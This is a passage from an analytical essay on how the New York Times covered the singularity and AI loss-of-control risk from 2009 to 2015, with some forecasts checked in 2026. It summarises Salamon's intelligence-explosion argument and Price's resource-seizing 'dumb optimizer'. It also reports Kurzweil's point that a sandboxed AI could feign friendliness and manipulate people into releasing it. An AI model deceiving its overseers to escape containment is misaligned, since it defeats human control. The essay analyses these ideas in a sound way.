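The school replied before the article appeared in print. Salim Ismail (2010), in *The New York Times explained*, called it "factually accurate" but too narrow, and said that the ten-week course was the core of the school. Its 80 students, from 35 countries, would spend the first week on home energy, clean water, food and waste. They would then study the new technologies and work in teams on products to help with those problems. Ismail added that the curriculum spent "significant time" on risks, and that even unlikely changes deserved study if their effects would be dramatic enough. He had a point about the article's balance, since it gives far more space to the executives than to the students. But Vance had attended the course that was running, which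 the school had chosen to offer.

John Horgan, a science writer who had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, called the Times article "an enormous puff piece" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He said the Times was inviting readers to take the singularity seriously because rich and clever people did. He wrote that he also knew clever Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He dismissed Huebner as sounding "as kooky as Kurzweil".

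Horgan's own argument came from biology. Kurzweil had argued that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics kept finding deeper layers of complexity. He also cited the Times, which had reported in the same weeks that ten years of genome research had produced few treatments. Horgan was making Bainbridge's objection, but with evidence. The evidence didn't prove that the treatments would never come, but it was a good reason to doubt that medicine had begun to advance exponentially.

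The New Atlantis largely agreed with Horgan and found the article "credulous and uninformative", though it enjoyed the anecdotes, especially one about a professor whose robot managed to fetch his pizza about a third of the time. It also reported that people at a futurist conference at Harvard were excited about the article just because it was in the Times. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* quoted the Times article at length.

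"Puff piece" is too harsh a label for Vance's article, which quotes four critics and often includes unflattering details about its subjects. But Huebner and Bainbridge appear very late and get only a few sentences each, with no reply from Kurzweil. The article ends with Kurzweil's son Ethan saying that people now see his father as "much less weird". It describes what Kurzweil eats, but a reader could finish it with little idea whether his argument works.

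### Lanier's church

Two months later, on 9 August, the Times opinion page published Lanier's *The First Church of Robotics* (2010), which attacked the whole outlook. Lanier, by then working with Microsoft's research division, began by criticizing the label "artificial intelligence", which he thought made ordinary engineering look like the creation of a new form of life. IBM had just shown a machine built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Lanier argued that the public would have understood its purpose much better if the company had presented it as a new kind of search engine.

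Lanier thought the label did harm because anyone who sees computers as people also comes to see people as computers. He cited a Google engineer who had reportedly said the company was scanning books so that an AI could read them. Lanier feared that software built in that spirit would reduce books to fragments and lose their authors' voices. He also thought the label helped people avoid responsibility. Silicon Valley would never let an algorithm design its next smartphone, he wrote, but it expected everyone else to let algorithms judge a student's progress or a homeowner's credit.

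Lanier then argued that engineers talk this way because they are as afraid of death as anyone. He pointed to Singularity University, which he said "preaches" that the Internet will suddenly come alive as a superintelligent AI, take over the world, and either kill people or store them forever as software. No one could measure whether a stored mind was still the person, so the belief rests on faith. He called it "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture", and asked engineers to keep their religion out of their work.

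Lanier's description of the school is a caricature. Vance had found people there looking for investments, and Kurzweil predicted a gradual merger, not a sudden awakening. The comparison with religion, which Horvitz had also made in 2009, doesn't show whether the predictions are true, since people's fears are sometimes correct. Lanier's point about the missing instrument is stronger. It applies to Kurzweil's plan for his father, because no test could tell him whether he had recovered Fredric or built a likeness. But it has no bearing on whether a machine could outthink people, because that depends only on what the machine can do.

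The passage on responsibility doesn't depend on any view about souls, and it has held up best. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010) welcomed the piece the same day and highlighted its argument about personhood. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* later objected that the religion wasn't new, citing the historian David Noble, who had traced religious hopes for technology much further back.

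### Living forever, in 2013

Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012, to work on machine learning and language, according to The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012). Google had earlier helped to fund his school. The following month the Times Magazine ran a short interview, *Ray Kurzweil says we're going to live forever* (2013). Asked to predict the year of his death, he said, "My plan is to stick around." He claimed that in about 15 years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and that by the 2030s people would have millions of tiny robots in their bodies to wipe out disease. As evidence he mentioned a scientist who had cured diabetes in rats with a device the size of a blood cell.

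He also joked that he could never phone the interviewer to report that he had lived forever, "because it's never forever". Some readers were still ready to trust him. *Planning for human immortality* (2013) cites his correct predictions of computer chess champions, the growth of the Internet and smaller mobile phones as reasons to do so. Those predictions all concern computing, where few people disputed his curve.

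In June 2013, *This man is not a cyborg* profiled Dmitry Itskov, a 32-year-old Russian with even bolder plans. He had made his money in online media and wanted to mass-produce artificial bodies that could hold the contents of a human brain. He called the project the 2045 Initiative, after the year he hoped to finish, and had put about $3 million into it. Like Kurzweil, he assumed that prices would plunge once production grew, which was also his answer to the worry that only the rich would benefit. The geneticist George Church, who was due to speak at Itskov's conference, told the Times that many dots in the plan "aren't connected" and that it was "not a real road map". His criticism is more useful than anything in the 2010 article because it comes from a sympathetic expert and names the problem. The Moscow Times' *Tycoon Wants to Move Mind to Machine* (2013) gave one of the missing dates,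 reporting that by 2025 surgeons would be able to transplant a brain into a life-support system, which they still cannot do.

### The forecasts in 2026

Several other dates printed in the Times have also passed. The eat-anything drug from Tierney's 2008 column did not arrive within ten years, and the weight-loss drugs that came later work largely by reducing appetite. A lecturer told Vance's executives that building a bacterium would be a junior-high-school project within ten years, but it was not one by 2020. Vance also quoted Vinge's 1993 prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years. That deadline passed in 2023, but Vinge's outer limit for the singularity was 2030, and he kept to it in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) still compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always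 20 years away. But AI systems already outdo human experts at a growing range of intellectual work, so Vinge's forecast looks much better now than Huebner's "ever". Kurzweil's medical forecasts have fared worse. His 2013 claim about life expectancy was supposed to come true around 2028. By 2024 he had moved the date to 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* he put it at "roughly 2032". He now also says that the gains will start with the people who are most diligent about their health, which makes the claim harder to check against national statistics. Those statistics give him little support so far, since gains in life expectancy have slowed in recent decades in the longest-living countries, as Ynetnews reported in July 2026. His predictions of tiny robots and brain backups are not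 due until the 2030s.

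## How much of the coverage concerned loss of control

The Times wrote a lot about Kurzweil's pills but explained very little about why anyone thought a superintelligence might be dangerous. The most detailed argument for the danger came from people at the Singularity Institute. Markoff gave their work one sentence in his May 2009 essay, and Vance's feature did not mention it.

### The Singularity Institute's argument

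Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the institute, set out the argument on 3 October 2009 in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, the opening talk at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Wood (2009), writing the same day under the same title, noted that none of her four claims depends on the details of any technology.

Salamon began with the claim that intelligence can transform the world, because a smarter agent finds more ways to reach its goals. She saw no reason to think that people were near the upper limit of intelligence. She argued that evolution slowly and blindly made humans more intelligent until they were just clever enough to develop culture, which then took over. If that is right, people are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation. She added that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more intelligence, so a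 capable machine would have a reason to build a smarter one that shared its goals, whatever they were.

Her second claim was that this could happen suddenly. The first digital mind would be hard to make, but it could then be copied, and if it could run on an ordinary computer there might soon be billions. Its designers could also change it, test the result within minutes and keep whatever worked, whereas raising a person takes 20 years.

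Third, Salamon claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone. A very powerful machine would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and most ways of rearranging people would kill them, even if the machine bore them no ill will. Some people hoped that machines would keep humans as trading partners, but she thought a superintelligence could design better ones. Others hoped that it would ignore people as people ignore ants. She replied that humans have left less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it. She also did not expect machines to come to share human values on their own. She thought that abstract values depend on how a mind is built, just as people's taste for fruit and dung beetles' taste for dung do.

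Her last claim was that an explosion could go very well if it was controlled from the start. Trying to steer it later would be like trying to control an atomic bomb as it went off. Engineers would have to give the machine the right goals beforehand, which is the idea behind Yudkowsky's friendly AI. They would have to get this one mind right the first time, but they would not need to understand every possible mind, just as a bridge builder does not need to understand every possible bridge.

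Salamon said that she would not rely on Moore's law, so Huebner's graphs of past innovation do little to weaken her argument. Bainbridge's objection to Kurzweil could weaken it more, because each improvement in a machine's design might make the next one harder to find. An intelligence explosion that stopped early or went slowly would give people time to correct their mistakes. The third claim is also open to dispute, because engineers don't pick goals at random, even if most possible goals would be fatal to people. Salamon could answer that human values are so complicated that goals close to them might still lead to disaster, but then her argument depends on how close is safe, which her talk didn't settle.

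### One sentence and one clause

Markoff's essay of about 1,200 words covers Yudkowsky in one 47-word sentence. The sentence states his job and his remedy, but gives no reason to think that a machine would turn out unfriendly. Readers had only the example of Skynet to suggest why one might. Of the three main articles, only the one on the Asilomar panel made loss of control a main subject, and it drew mostly on researchers who doubted that humans would lose control.

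Vance mentioned loss of control in one clause, about technologists who fear "a runaway artificial intelligence that subjugates humans". It comes at the end of a list of critics, after environmentalists and religious groups, and the next paragraph is about a television show. Later he wrote that Kurzweil accepted that grim outcomes were possible "but prefers to think positively". Vance described other people's concerns in more detail. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson kept a pantry of Spam and honey in case of a viral outbreak or attack, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, expected political conflict over new technology.

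The institute's supporters noticed at once that Vance had left it out. One of them suggested that it might have to give up the word "singularity", which people now associated with utopian storytelling.

### The Singularity Summit

Reporters in New York could have heard Salamon in person at the 2009 Summit, held at the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan. The institute had founded the conference with Kurzweil and Thiel at Stanford in 2006, and this was its first time on the East Coast. *Machine Intelligence*, an article for Forbes (Myers, 2009), put attendance at more than 800, with weekend tickets at $498.

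The Times apparently printed no report on that Summit or on those of 2010, 2011 and 2012, though it is hard to be sure. MIRI's archive page for the conferences, *Singularity Summit*, mentions coverage in TIME magazine but none in the Times, which the institute would have had good reason to advertise.

The journalists who attended differed in how much of the argument they reported. Myers quoted Vassar, the institute's president, as saying that people after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish", but did not explain why. She balanced this with the view of a Berkeley doctoral student who had not attended and said nobody he worked with ever mentioned the singularity. Koski (2009), in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone*, noticed how casually people referred to Skynet. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) began with Salamon's talk and found "plenty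 of reasons to worry" in the discussions.

Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, by Ronald Bailey, gives the fullest account of the danger. Bailey explained that machines might develop values by which people were just matter better used as computer hardware. He also reported an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers suggested starting a self-improving AI inside a sealed computing environment and letting it out only if it turned out to be nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to find out, and that the machine could then pretend to be friendly and manipulate them into releasing it. Vinge had made much the same point in 1993, but Vance's readers would not have expected it from Kurzweil, the Times's favourite optimist.

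Bailey also reported that Thiel asked for a show of hands on which of seven scenarios worried the audience most. By Bailey's estimate, about 5% chose the one in which robots kill everyone, 30% chose biological terrorism, and another 30% chose the singularity taking too long to arrive. He was judging by eye, and his figures add up to 110%, but the gap between 5% and 30% is too wide for that to matter much. The Times's neglect is easier to understand given that few people even at the institute's own conference worried most about the danger that concerned the institute.

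The Summit's programme may partly explain this. *The Singularity Wars*, a post by a supporter of the institute, called the Summit "always off-topic" for the institute and closer to Singularity University. Only a handful of the 31 sessions in the 2009 archive have titles about making advanced AI safe or large risks. Others covered longevity, self-driving cars and venture capital. A reporter might still have found a good story there in 2010, when the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind.

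Singularity University took over the Summit in December 2012. On 30 January 2013 the institute announced its new name, MIRI, and described the change as a move to "a singular focus on research". A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* who had read the board's minutes wrote that Kurzweil had been a director of the institute, mostly without knowing it.

### Thirty years of articles

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the Asilomar panel, used a much larger sample than these three articles. Fast and Horvitz collected the more than three million articles that the Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, and found just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

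Three paid online workers then read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The concerns included loss of control, for which Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet as an example. A concern counted if at least one of the three workers marked it.

The workers found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, which is under 3% of the paragraphs. But the share of AI articles that raised this concern had more than tripled since the 1980s. "Doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely associated with AI between 2010 and 2015. Overall AI coverage reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Over the whole period, there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones.

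With so few mentions, a handful of articles could change a year's figure considerably, so the tripling is less reliable than it sounds. The labels are also imperfect. Fast and Horvitz checked the label for military applications and found that 81% of the paragraphs marked by at least one worker really discussed the subject. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph removed the errors but also excluded 41% of the genuine cases. If the label for loss of control was about as reliable, fewer than 190 of the 231 mentions were genuine.

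An article also counted in full if a single paragraph raised the concern. Vance's feature, which mentioned runaway AI in one clause, could therefore have counted as much as an article entirely about it. The figures measure how often the subject came up, not how often a reporter explained it.

Fast and Horvitz could not say why coverage rose sharply in late 2009. They noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and Markoff's front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. They quoted the story's opening as an example of growing fear about loss of control. Horvitz was the main voice in that story, so he had helped create some of the coverage he later counted. His involvement is a reason to be wary of attributing much of the rise to the meeting, though it doesn't undermine the counts, because other people did the labelling. One front-page story could also hardly have kept coverage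 high for six years.

The two researchers also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI. Concern about loss of control followed a similar trend there. This suggests the pattern was not unique to the Times, though Reddit users also read the news and may have been influenced by it.

### Watson and deep learning

Between 2011 and 2013 the Times had plenty of progress in AI to report, and Markoff usually connected it with jobs. In February 2011 Watson, the IBM machine that Lanier had written about, beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, began with a line from *The Simpsons* that one of the losers, Ken Jennings, wrote on his screen: "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." In an essay the same week, which History of Information quotes, Markoff gave a serious warning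 that almost any job that involved answering questions or doing business by telephone would soon be at risk, and he compared this to what cash machines had done to bank tellers.

In 2012 Markoff reported on deep learning, the neural-network method behind much of the progress that Selman later said had changed researchers' minds. One article described a Google network that Andrew Ng of the Asilomar panel had helped to build, and which had taught itself to recognise cats. In *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, published that November, the danger he raised was again that robots might replace workers.

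### A philosopher in a taxi

The Times did publish a proper argument for the danger on 27 January 2013, but its author was a philosopher, Huw Price, who held a chair at Cambridge. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the paper's Opinionator blog, described sharing a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. By the time of the essay, Price was setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and the cosmologist Martin Rees.

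Price was less pessimistic than Tallinn had been in the taxi. His argument began with the limits on the human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 1,000 calories a day. Human intelligence is therefore an accident of biology, yet it lets people dominate their environment. It has hardly changed for thousands of years, and machines free of those limits may eventually do what brains do, much faster and better. Price saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through such a change in reasonable shape.

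Price spent much of the essay answering people who think that machines will never get that far. To those who said that no one could define intelligence, he replied that what matters is how well a machine can control its surroundings. He asked those who saw a fundamental difference between minds and computers which stage of evolution a machine could match, such as a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name something that biology did next and no machine could do. This is a good challenge to Fortnow, who had written in 2009 that people are more than Turing machines. It doesn't help to estimate how soon a machine might get there, and Price claimed only that it could happen on a time scale people had reason to care about.

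Price wrote that people who worried about AI often thought the main threat might come from accidents with "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals such as making IKEA furniture. Such a machine might work out that it could make vastly more furniture by taking over resources that people need to survive. This is Salamon's third claim in plain terms. Fast and Horvitz's search would have missed Price's paragraph because it contains none of their three terms. The Times also prints the abbreviation as "A.I.", so a literal search for "AI" would have missed other paragraphs.

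Much of Price's case rests on putting the burden of proof on sceptics. He asked them whether they would bet their grandchildren's lives on being right, and he endorsed Tallinn's comparison of such precautions to wearing a seat belt. That argument is enough to justify a small research centre, which is what he wanted. Anyone proposing a larger sacrifice, such as stopping useful research, would need a better idea of how likely a disaster was. Price also said little about how to make such machines safe, which was the institute's main concern.

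The essay did not persuade every reader. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters, the post *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* welcomed the attention but complained that the comments from Times readers "all miss the point".

### After the famous warnings

News reporters were slower to take up the subject. When the Times covered Horvitz's hundred-year study in 2014, it listed scientists' fears that AI would displace workers, turn warfare over to robots and make surveillance easier, in a passage that Fast and Horvitz quote. By then, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning publicly about advanced AI. Another Times article, which Fast and Horvitz date to 2015, tried to explain their concerns, beginning with the fear that machines would make decisions as people do but without any morality. This fear is closer to loss of control, though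 Salamon's machine would be dangerous because of its goals, whether or not it could reason about right and wrong.

Bill Gates had joined those giving warnings by May 2015, when Markoff wrote about a Pentagon robotics contest under the headline *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*. Markoff had also begun with the Terminator in 2009, when he reassured readers by pointing to the field's missed deadlines. Robots' difficulty with simple physical tasks is a fair answer to the film but a poor one to Salamon, who had imagined a machine that started with almost no physical power and could only put words and pictures on a screen. She expected it to gain physical power by persuading people to act for it.
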